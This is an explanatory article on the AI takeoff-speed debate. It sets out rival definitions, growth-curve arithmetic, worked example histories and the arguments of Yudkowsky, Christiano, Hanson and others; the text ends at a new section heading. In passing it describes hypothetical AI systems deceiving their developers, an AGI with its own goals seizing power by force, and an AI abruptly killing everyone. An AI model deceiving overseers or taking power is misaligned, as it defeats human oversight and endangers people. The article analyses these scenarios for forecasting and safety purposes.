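# Continuous and discontinuous AI takeoff: the separate questions inside the dispute

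## What the takeoff dispute is about

In forecasts about artificial intelligence, *takeoff* means the transition from AI that matters somewhat to AI that exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies progress, describes it more loosely as a change from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Since at least 2008, people have disagreed about whether takeoff would last days or decades and whether the world would notice it beginning. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so they rely on arguments, historical comparisons and, more recently, mathematical models.

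Two milestones come up constantly. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that could do essentially all the intellectual tasks that people do. Older texts often call it "human-level" or "high-level machine intelligence". *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best people at nearly all of those tasks. Neither term has a precise boundary, and definitions vary between authors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, defines AGI as AI that performs most economically valuable work at human level or above. The choice of definition matters a good deal. The study cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour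 was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap arises because full automation also requires somebody to deploy the machines, and part probably comes from differences in wording.

Definitions also differ on when takeoff starts and ends. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the classic definition, the time from AGI to superintelligence. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, instead measures the time from when AI could easily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks to when it could take over all of them. Since AI that can do all cognitive tasks is AGI, Davidson's takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, and a "three-year takeoff" refers to a different period under each definition.

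### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the argument is about the shape of growth curves, and small numbers are enough to show the three shapes that matter. Suppose some quantity, such as an economy's output, is 1 today and reaches 2 in four years.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, here a quarter. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so the doubling time stays constant: four years for the first doubling, four for the second, four for every one after that. In hyperbolic growth the doubling times shrink. The first doubling takes four years, the second two, the third one, the fourth six months. Since 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 8, infinitely many doublings fit into eight years. (The formula is 8/(8 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years that have passed.)

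| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 7 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 7.5 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |

For the first four years, an observer with imperfect data could hardly tell the curves apart, and the hyperbolic curve is the lowest. By year seven and a half, it is more than four times as high as the exponential curve. The hyperbolic formula reaches infinity at year eight, which no real quantity can do, so some shortage must slow the growth before then, though the formula can't be used to predict when.

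None of these curves contains a jump. A jump would be a move from 2 to 8 overnight, which no reasonable continuation of the first four years would have predicted. The hyperbolic curve also gets from 2 to 8, but it takes three years and passes through 3, 4 and 5 on the way. This is why "continuous" and "slow" are different claims. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares fast but continuous change to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away but skiing down would still be dangerous.

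World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so it grows just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%. If the economy moved through these three growth rates in order, its doubling times would shrink, as in the last column of the table. Going straight from the first rate to the third would look much more like a jump.

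### From Good's conjecture to the economic models

In a 1965 paper that predates the takeoff dispute, the British mathematician Irving John Good conjectured that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats the paper as the source of this line of thought. Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) opens with the paragraph in which Good made this conjecture.

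The speed of AI takeoff became a public dispute in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects them ("foom" is the debaters' word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly). Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, which unfolded over decades as one invention made the next possible, with no single day on which it happened. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson also thought the first human-like AIs would be copies of scanned human brains, a part of his case that looks weaker now because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning.

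Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined takeoff speeds by duration. According to AI Impacts, it describes a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took over from Hanson in arguing the gradualist side. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of AGI is easier to build than AGI, so somebody will build it first, and that this version would already transform the world. He called this a slow takeoff, although it would play out over years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

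In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage and then argued with its author, Christiano, in a chat room. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is the transcript.

Since 2023 people have also built mathematical models of takeoff. Astral Codex Ten sums up Davidson's model as predicting about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson himself put about 10% on a takeoff shorter than three months, and warned that this number in particular was not robust. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI followed with GATE, which joins a forecast of AI capability to a model of the wider economy. Sarma and colleagues value Davidson's model mainly for making its assumptions explicit. They also point out that its output depends heavily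 on how quickly and completely AI can take over research tasks, which is very uncertain, and that no one has systematically replicated the model. The modelling has given the two sides a common set of parameters, but they can still disagree about the values.

### The disagreement about the years before AGI

The two sides mostly agree about what a superhuman machine would do. Christiano accepts that powerful AI can help develop better AI and that runaway growth will result. Astral Codex Ten quotes him saying so while he argues against a jump. He and Yudkowsky disagree about the period before this happens.

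Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, both expect AGI in 2040 and superintelligence within a year of it, but disagree about what the world will look like in 2038. Ann expects that AI systems nearly as good as AGI will already do a large share of the world's research, the economy will be growing by 20% a year, and governments will be preoccupied with AI. Ben expects that there will be some useful AI tools, growth will be ordinary, and many experts will still think AGI is thirty years away. They therefore also disagree about nearly everything people could do to prepare.

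Ann's view is close to Christiano's and Ben's to Yudkowsky's, though Yudkowsky would state his more starkly. Christiano had described a fast takeoff as one in which economic growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky objects that this also misdescribes his view. He expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone, with no year of 3,000% growth.

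The words "fast" and "slow" are confusing here. Christiano noted that, on his account, a slow takeoff means AI has a *larger* effect on the world, sooner. A later forum post made the same complaint in its title, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's wording was disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to come later, counting from today. The two men are holding different dates fixed. If superintelligence arrives on the same date on both views, as it does for Ann and Ben, then the gradual path brings more change earlier. If only the present is fixed, either path could bring big changes first. Half-capable AI might speed up research and bring all the later stages forward, or somebody might find a missing insight before half-capable AI has had time to spread. Which of these is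 more likely is part of the dispute.

Ann and Ben both disagree more with a third group than with each other. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI as a threat to humanity's survival expect something called AGI very soon, but don't think it will change very much. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that these sceptics expect AGI to keep economic growth in the richest countries at its usual 2% a year for a while longer, or perhaps to add half a percentage point. They expect no takeoff, whereas even people who hold the "slow" view in her comparison expect the world to become unrecognisable within years once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists.

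People's expectations about takeoff affect what they would do now. Astral Codex Ten sets out the usual reasoning. In a gradual takeoff, there are warnings, so researchers can learn from mistakes with systems a little below human level and governments have time to react, but the outcome depends on many competing firms and states that no one controls. In an abrupt takeoff, the methods for keeping AI under control have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, and almost everything depends on whoever gets there first. A six-month lead might mean little in a gradual takeoff, but Cotra points out that in an abrupt one it could become a lead of centuries in weapons technology. A commenter quoted by Astral Codex Ten finds the gradual version possibly more frightening, because a plan made today would have to work in a world that has already changed several times.

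### The questions inside the dispute

A *crux* is a question whose answer, if it changed, would change a person's conclusion. Suppose one woman expects an abrupt takeoff because she thinks general intelligence depends on a single missing insight. Good evidence that it requires many small insights, each useful alone, should change her mind. The same evidence would have little effect on a man who expects an abrupt takeoff because he thinks AI will soon redesign itself. They reach the same conclusion but share no crux, so refuting one person's argument does not refute the other's.

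Sarma and colleagues count the speed of capability gain as one crux in forecasting AGI. The other two on their list are whether larger versions of present methods will be enough to reach it, and how fast the economy would absorb it. Keeping these apart already dissolves some quarrels. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may, as they note, both be right. But the speed of takeoff is itself several questions:

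- What quantity is growing, over what period, and how large a departure from the earlier trend counts as a jump?
- Could one insight, or one more increase in size, carry AI from weak to strong without any help from AI in the research?
- How much better does AI get each time the total effort that has gone into research doubles?
- At what point does AI's part in making better AI cause progress to speed up?
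- When AGI arrives, will there be enough hardware to run it on a huge scale at once, or will a shortage of hardware hold it back?
- How long does it take for an ability that exists in one laboratory to change the economy?
- Does an answer to one of these questions commit a person to particular answers to the others?
- Is there a single disagreement underneath, about what kind of thing intelligence is, that produces all the rest?

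## Continuity, speed and the yardsticks used to measure them

When the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett asked people who expected a "slow" or "fast" takeoff what they meant, their answers often surprised him. He collected more than ten definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. Four yardsticks come up most often: Katja Grace's measure of discontinuity, Bostrom's three speeds, Christiano's test on world output, and Davidson's count of tasks, which postdates Barnett's list. People who use different yardsticks can agree about every event in a takeoff and still describe it in opposite terms.

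### Discontinuity in years of progress

Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, calls an advance a *discontinuity* if it lifts some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress. Its size is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain. Her example in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* is the rating of the best chess programs, which jumped in 2007 by slightly more than five years' worth of earlier progress.

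AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how to measure a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate, minus the time since the last record. Suppose the record on some measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred, so the chess programs of 2007 reached neither threshold. Because the method subtracts elapsed time, a field that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress in a day has no discontinuity, even though the sudden jump would surprise people at the time.

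AI Impacts leaves measures that start at zero out of its count, because the first step up from zero always equals infinitely many years of progress in Grace's units. For example, the number of scooters of a certain brand went from zero to one on the first day of production. The number of AGIs will also go from zero to one if anybody ever builds one, whether takeoff is smooth or abrupt.

The calculation is easy, but it depends on a judgement about what the earlier trend was. AI Impacts fits either a straight line or an exponential curve, prefers the exponential when in doubt, and generally doesn't recognise a new, faster trend until its third data point. It reserves the word "robust" for clear departures from an established trend, because a point that misses a line drawn through sparse or noisy data isn't very surprising.

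### Cliffs, and the trouble with the word "continuous"

Mathematicians use "continuous" differently. They call a curve discontinuous where it jumps from one value to another without passing through the values in between. The simplest example is the step function, which is 0 before a certain moment and 1 afterwards.

Unlike the step, the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + *e*^(−*kt*)), where *t* is time in years and *k* sets the steepness, is continuous however large *k* is. It climbs from 10% to 90% of its full height in about 4.4/*k* years, so the climb takes a year if *k* is 4.4 and a day if *k* is 1,600. But on a chart with one point per month, nobody could tell the one-day climb from the step.

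Even when AI capabilities rise very quickly, it can matter whether they rise continuously or in a jump. A continuous rise passes through intermediate systems that a jump would skip. Such a system might reason about unfamiliar problems only within narrow limits, or try to deceive its developers and do it badly, and they could learn a good deal from watching it. But continuity helps only if the rise lasts long enough for someone to study these systems, and nobody would have time if it took a day.

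No evidence could settle whether a takeoff was continuous in the strict mathematical sense. AI companies release separate systems on separate dates, so every record of progress moves in steps, and anyone can draw a continuous curve through a finite number of points. Grace's definition avoids this problem by comparing what happened with a forecast from the earlier trend. Barnett built on it when he defined *continuous takeoff* as a scenario in which powerful AI develops roughly as people would have expected from past progress.

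Barnett reports that some readers objected to the word "continuous" because a curve can be continuous without being gradual, like the one-day climb. They thought "gradual" or "incremental" would describe the idea better. He also raises a difficulty from Hanson, who sees economic history as a series of growth modes, each faster than the last. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster in 1800 who extrapolated from the previous hundred years would have been badly wrong. The Industrial Revolution was a break from that forecaster's trend, but someone who fits one accelerating curve to ten thousand years of output can call it a continuation.

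Another objection is that continuity has little to do with predictability. A staircase with equal steps at equal intervals is discontinuous, but the next step is easy to predict. It is hard to tell where an S-shaped curve will level off before it starts to bend, even though the curve is continuous. People usually want to know whether future progress will resemble past progress, which "regular" or "irregular" would express more directly. These objections are fair, but people in this debate still use "continuity", nearly always in Grace's sense or something close to it.

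Yudkowsky instead complains that continuity is too easy to find. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he predicts that after any abrupt takeoff, people will be able to look back and point to earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. He doesn't think that earlier reactor would have helped anyone who was waiting for a weak reactor to change the world before a strong one did.

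AI Impacts notes that a feedback loop in which each improvement speeds up the next isn't strictly a discontinuity either. A fast enough loop would still look much like one to the people living through it.

### Three ways of timing a takeoff

Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when a system is roughly at human level. The endpoint, as Barnett quotes him, is strong superintelligence, a level "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". This is a higher standard than far surpassing the best individual people. Bostrom sorts takeoffs into those lasting decades or centuries, months or years, and minutes to days. These categories don't cover a takeoff of three weeks, but they correspond to real differences in how much time people would have to respond.

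Timing a takeoff from human-level AI is difficult because the starting point is unclear. Tobias Baumann, whose proposal Barnett also describes, expects AI to overtake people in some fields well before others, so there may never be a moment when a system is "at human level". He would measure how quickly autonomous AI systems increase their share of the world's economic activity. He also allows for alternatives to calendar time. Economic time adjusts for the rate of growth, so six months in which the economy doubles count as longer than six ordinary months, and political time adjusts for the rate of social change.

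Davidson counts tasks instead of relying on a human-level moment. His *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by its share of everything people earned in 2020, regardless of how many people did it. A task is "cognitive" if the human brain does it or somebody could do it remotely. A plumber's cognitive tasks include working out what is wrong with the pipes and deciding what to do from second to second, but not turning the wrench.

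AI can *readily* do a task, in Davidson's sense, if the necessary engineering and changes to how the work is organised would be profitable, and organisations could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. AI that can do half of all cognitive tasks hasn't automated half of them if there is only enough hardware to run one copy. Davidson's main measure of takeoff speed is the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of tasks and when it could readily automate 100%.

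Because this definition refers to tasks AI could perform, takeoff can proceed even if no firm buys the software. Davidson therefore separates *capabilities takeoff*, which concerns what AI can do, from *impact takeoff*, the passage from a significant effect on the world to a transformative one. Either can be faster. Impact takeoff might be slower if regulators kept AGI out of most industries and let it in over several decades. Or regulators might keep nearly all AI out of the economy until an AGI with goals of its own took power by force, in which case the impact would arrive all at once after years of steady technical progress. Davidson suspects that impact takeoff is more important, but he trusts his forecasts of capabilities more. He admits that the starting and finishing points are fairly arbitrary and that nobody can directly measure the share of tasks AI could perform today.

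Christiano's test uses only world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. He adds that a slow takeoff would also have an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The idea is that AI should have a moderately large effect for several years before it has an enormous one. The four-year period has to end before the one-year doubling begins. If the two could overlap, the four years ending with the one-year doubling would almost always show a doubling too, and almost no takeoff would count as fast.

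In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky accepts this test if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling of output. He says he would then happily argue that no four-year doubling comes before it.

The test gives no answer if output never doubles within a year, because there is then no fast year for the slow years to precede. Barnett calls it "no takeoff" if growth never becomes very high after AI is developed, where "very high" means perhaps more than 30% a year. This could happen even if superintelligent computers existed. But an economy that grew by 35% a year for a decade would exceed that threshold and become twenty times as large without doubling in any one year, so the basic test could not classify it.

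Davidson turns the same idea into a scale by dividing each doubling time of the economy by the next. If successive doublings took 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. In a table he calculated from David Roodman's data on world output since 5000 BC, the highest ratio is 2.7, in the nineteenth century. AI Impacts found that there may have been a ratio above 4 around the agricultural revolution, where the table begins. So a fast takeoff in this sense would have at most one precedent.

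### Four combinations

Continuity and speed are separate properties, so a takeoff can combine them in four ways. The table measures speed by Davidson's interval, with twenty years as slow and two as fast.

| | 20 years from 20% to 100% of tasks | 2 years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Each year AI can do about four percentage points more, as the earlier trend predicted. | The share has already been more than doubling every year, and it goes on doing so. |
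| Discontinuous | One discovery takes AI from 20% to 60% within a week. The rest needs two more decades of ordinary research. | One discovery takes AI from 20% to 90% within a week. The last tasks follow within two years. |

The bottom left box gets the least attention, probably because people who imagine a jump tend to assume it completes the takeoff. Progress after a jump could still be slow, because the remaining tasks might be much harder or the discovery might produce systems that are too expensive to run in large numbers. A jump makes the takeoff shorter than it would otherwise have been, but doesn't determine its total length.

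The top right box causes most of the confusion, because one person will call it slow since there is no jump, and another will call it fast since it is over in two years. The word "slow" alone doesn't distinguish between the two boxes on the left. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by two writers from outside OpenAI, defends the combination at the top left and notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, usually says only "slow takeoff". The piece assumes he means continuous as well.

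Older texts also use "hard" and "soft", which add a third property, how unevenly the gains are distributed between projects. Barnett traces "hard takeoff" to Yudkowsky's picture of a single AI that quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. Hanson denies that one project would get so far ahead of the others, so people often class his view as "slow", even though he has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about the distribution of gains, which the table's rows and columns don't show.

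### One history on all four yardsticks

In one invented history, AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2030, and that share has been growing by 60% a year since 2025. Three years later AI can automate all of them, and by mid-2033 there is superintelligence. The economy takes longer to respond.

| Year | Tasks AI could do at the start of the year | Growth of world output during the year | Output at the end of the year (start of 2030 = 100) |
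|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 3% | 103 |
| 2031 | 34% | 5% | 108 |
| 2032 | 58% | 8% | 117 |
| 2033 | 100% | 12% | 131 |
| 2034 | 100% | 100% | 262 |

Bostrom would call this takeoff moderate, since it takes six months to get from human level to superintelligence. His category is wide enough that the takeoff would still be moderate if it took another two years to reach his stricter standard, an intelligence beyond all of humanity combined.

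Davidson's answer is three years, from the start of 2030 to the start of 2033. The six months after that and the boom of 2034 don't affect it.

The takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, because output rises by only 31% in the four years before 2034 and then doubles in one. The ratio of doubling times shows this even more clearly. If the economy was growing by 3% a year before 2030, the doubling that ended with 2033 took about 18 years and the next took one. The ratio is therefore about 18, and a ratio of 4 would already count as fast.

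Grace's measure shows no discontinuity in capability. Growing at 60% a year, the share of tasks would have taken about 3.4 years to rise from 20% to 100%. It took three, so AI reached 100% about five months ahead of the trend, whereas AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial only if it is at least ten years ahead. The share can't rise above 100%, so it can't measure progress in the last six months. Suppose that a broader measure of capability, without a ceiling, also stays within a year of its trend until the middle of 2033.

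Two people could both have written down this table in 2029 and been right in every row, even though one predicted a fast takeoff and the other a moderate, continuous one. They may have argued for years about which it would be.

A small change to the economy reverses the result of one test but not the others. Suppose output grows by 8%, 12%, 25% and 35% in the four years before it doubles in 2034, perhaps because firms adopt existing technology faster. It then rises from 100 to 204 by the start of 2034. Because output has doubled over four years before doubling in one, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, even though the same machines became available on the same dates.

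The comparison also quantifies Christiano's point that a "slow" takeoff has larger effects earlier. Both economies double in 2034, but at the start of that year the slow-takeoff economy is already more than 50% larger than the other. This is almost true by definition, because if the first one-year doubling happens on the same date, a takeoff counts as slow only if the economy has already doubled at a pace that was fast by any historical standard.

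The dates in the worked example were set to be the same. Davidson expects that, for a given difficulty of building AGI, a faster takeoff would mean AGI arrives later, because the weaker systems before it do less to speed up AI research.

### The choice of graph

The history above was continuous in capability, but by Grace's measure it was discontinuous in world output. At 3% a year, output takes a little over 23 years to double. The doubling in 2034 therefore fits more than 23 years' worth of growth into one year, a discontinuity of about 22 years, well above the ten-year threshold.

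But this takes the growth rate from before 2030 as the trend. From 2030 to 2033 output grew by about 7% a year on average. At that rate, the doubling equals ten years of growth, or a discontinuity of nine years, just below the ten-year threshold. The result also depends on how often someone measures output. If output rises evenly through 2034, each month adds just under two years of growth at the old 3% rate, so monthly figures would never show a ten-year discontinuity in a single month, but annual figures might show one.

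The scale of the graph matters in much the same way. Between 2025 and 2030, the share of tasks in the invented history rose from about 2% to 20%, or 3.6 percentage points a year. On ordinary graph paper, a straight line through those two points would reach 100% in 2052, but the share is already at 100% in 2033, nineteen years ahead of the line. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, growth at a constant percentage rate makes a straight line, and the 2033 observation lies almost on the line through the same two points.

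AI Impacts leans towards exponential trends, so it would probably prefer the second reading, which seems right for a quantity that has grown by 60% a year. But the logarithmic line isn't the true one either, because a year after AGI it would put the share at 160%.

A broad measure can grow smoothly even when one of its parts jumps. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering imagines a world economy made up of a hundred equally important components. If one of them suddenly becomes ten times as large, the total rises by 9%. At a normal growth rate of 3% a year, the component would have taken 78 years to grow that much, and the total about three years. The essay suggests that this is why the size of the world economy has never jumped the way aircraft performance did.

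The reverse can also happen, with a component that grows steadily producing an abrupt change in the total. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into the part driven by AI and everything else. In an invented example, everything else grows by 3% a year, while the AI part starts at about 0.2% of the total and quadruples every year. Total output then grows by roughly 4%, 6%, 13% and 37% in the first four years and doubles in the fifth. Because it rose by only 69% over those first four years, this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though the AI part never departed from its trend. If the AI part tripled every year instead, output would more than double in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as slow, although the AI part grows exponentially in both cases. A forecaster who commented on the same post expects takeoff to be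 fast on some measures of output and slow on other plausible ones, depending on how much value one assigns to AI research compared with other intellectual work.

Progress can also be continuous in technical ideas but discontinuous in performance. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo introduced very few new methods, so a graph of AI techniques would show no break, but it broke the trend in how well computers play Go.

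Cotra would rather measure takeoff by changes that people outside AI companies would notice. On Planned Obsolescence she proposes using progress in physical technologies such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, measured by how many years of progress at the old human pace these fields make in each calendar year. Suppose that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields. On what she describes as the classic fast view, AI then spends some months improving its own software while physical technology hardly changes. After that, inventions that would have taken people centuries arrive within months, weeks or even days. A graph of physical technology from 2026 to 2029 would look like a cliff. Cotra notes that a graph of AI's cognitive abilities over the same years would rise rapidly but smoothly.

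## Whether capability could jump without self-improvement

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI's own work on AI compresses years of progress into months or less. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, they disagree about whether to expect a jump that could happen without any such work, in which one discovery or one increase in a system's size takes AI from well below human level to human level or beyond. Yudkowsky expects such a jump, while Christiano and Hanson don't.

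How a jump would happen depends on what is holding AGI back. If researchers already know how to build it and lack only computing power, the last increase in computing power would have to raise capability much more than earlier increases did. If they are missing an idea, whether capability jumps depends on how much that idea adds to what they already have.

### How many breakthroughs remain

The fewer breakthroughs AGI still requires, the more each has to contribute. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* assumes for simplicity that these breakthroughs are all about the same size. If four are left, the last covers a quarter of the remaining distance to AGI, and if a hundred are left, it covers one percent.

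The AI researcher Stuart Russell has named four such advances: understanding language and common sense, learning that builds on earlier learning, discovering hierarchy, and deciding what to think about next. But each of these might be a series of smaller advances. By the same post's rough count, AI has so far had three major paradigms (hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps thirty smaller breakthroughs. "Few" would mean at most two more paradigms and nine more breakthroughs. The writers admit they haven't settled on what a breakthrough is, so the number depends on how finely one divides the work. "Few" also includes zero, and if AGI needs no new idea, the jump would have to come from scale.

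Some people think intelligence is simple and so expect AI to need few breakthroughs. Their reasons, according to AI Impacts, are that evolution found intelligence relatively quickly and that the mental moves Go requires may be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things before, and jumps were still rare. Expecting a jump on these grounds therefore requires a reason to think intelligence is simpler than other inventions, and AI Impacts knew of no strong one.

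Christiano's main reply is that many people are already looking for improvements. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work, and that this becomes more certain the longer people have been looking. He expects exceptions in neglected fields. AlphaGo may be one, because computer Go went from programmers working alone to a large team at DeepMind, and progress might look ordinary on a graph that accounts for the extra spending. He expects that before AGI arrives, companies will have spent so much on AI that they are short of skilled people rather than money. Somebody would then already have built and sold a slightly worse version of it.

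Yudkowsky answers with counterexamples. In his discussion with Christiano, he says that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shocked specialists even though they had already seen the first AlphaFold. Its components may have had precedents elsewhere in the field, but Yudkowsky thinks only DeepMind knew how to combine them. More generally, he denies that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights must have 95% of the ability of a system with all 20.

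Bitcoin fits Christiano's exception, since hardly anyone was working on cryptocurrencies and they were worth almost nothing. AlphaFold 2 is harder for him to explain, because many laboratories had worked on proteins for decades. But if he is right about spending, the AI industry would have far more money just before AGI than those laboratories had.

### A last missing part

Some breakthroughs may add much more capability than others, and the last one might make all the others work. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes a machine that becomes far more powerful when somebody adds the final gear. The standard example is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* points out that getting 99% of the way to an emulation would presumably give far less than 99% of the abilities. For example, a simulation built from a map of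 every cell would do nothing useful if the team still lacked a rule for how the connections change.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that the part missing from today's AI might be long-term memory or the ability to keep learning after training, and adds that there could be a dozen other candidates. It answers the question in its title with "Probably", but says that nobody knows how far away any threshold is. A model three or four times larger might be enough, or AGI might take a new design and ten more years of science. This uncertainty is a good reason not to rule out a jump, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

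Christiano considers whether general ability might appear at a threshold of *universality*, beyond which a system could keep learning on its own and reach any level given enough time. He expects the first universal systems to be weak, though he grants that it is easy to imagine early AI as a person with a handicap who crosses the threshold when the handicap disappears. He argues that designers want useful systems, so if universality is very valuable, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it early. In 2018 he even thought researchers could already build a universal system but had no reason to, because it would be extremely slow.

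Yudkowsky finds it very plausible that the first universal systems will be weak, but he objects in Yudkowsky and Christiano that this leaves open how long they will stay weak. After an exciting result, a laboratory might give the system a hundred times more computing power, and nothing in Christiano's argument shows that the next stage would take years. The system might also start with abilities early humans lacked, such as writing code and doing exact arithmetic.

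Brain emulation shows why this interval matters. Suppose the first complete emulation runs at a thousandth of the speed of a real brain, and affordable hardware doubles in power every two years. The emulation would take about twenty years to reach human speed, so completing it would have caused no jump in useful work. If it ran at half speed from the start, almost all of the jump would happen on the first day.

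A technology that improves steadily might suddenly become valuable when it passes some threshold, as boats do when they can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies with the example of a gun that is worth a hundred times more if its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the better gun will also be much more expensive, and value for money will hardly jump. This argument works if manufacturers know about the threshold and can reach it by spending more, but they can't buy a missing part early if they don't know what it is.

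### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence comes from biology. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* says the chief anatomical difference is that ours are three or four times larger. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons also roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, but with much less dramatic results. If a similar increase between chimpanzees and humans led to spaceships, then one of the many increases in the size of AI systems could have a similarly large effect.

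The change was also quick by evolutionary standards. About seven million years separate humans from chimpanzee-like ancestors, or 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. Astral Codex Ten calculates that the same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, though it calls the comparison forced.

Christiano answers that natural selection wasn't favouring the chimpanzees that were best at technology, science or passing on knowledge. The traits that evolution selects for change smoothly, but other abilities can jump as a side effect. AI companies will try to make AI useful, so they should find any simple change that makes it much more useful. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs better and better products for years but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but a company that cared about profit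 would have opened one much earlier.

In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky agrees that the curve should look somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability. But he thinks the human case shows what is possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Evolution added a fairly small number of genes to an animal much like a chimpanzee, and the result could eventually do nuclear physics. He concludes that some small changes to a mind must open up many fields at once, and that researchers might find one before weaker AI has had time to transform the economy. In his view, Christiano shows only that AI might develop differently from human intelligence, and then treats smooth progress as the default.

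In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo separates two claims in Christiano's answer. He assigns a 50% probability to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, but only 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue whatever makes AI more capable.

Ngo doubts the first claim partly because culture may become useful abruptly. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners before an error, but at 95% it passes through about twenty. A slightly better memory could therefore double how long a skill survives. A commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can pass on might still grow smoothly. Ngo agreed that his argument wasn't conclusive.

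He doubts the second claim because researchers can spend a long time looking in the wrong direction and miss simple improvements. A good reply in the same discussion is that even if people search badly, they keep the AI systems that are more useful, whereas evolution never kept animals for being better at science.

If Ngo's two claims are independent, there is only a 15% chance that both are true. A commenter asked why he hadn't moved much further towards Yudkowsky's view. Ngo replied that after several layers of argument about arguments, he was no longer confident that they were discussing the right thing. Astral Codex Ten also came to give the comparison little weight. The comparison offers one example of an abrupt change, which shows that such changes can happen but is weak evidence of how often they do.

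### Jumps in past technologies

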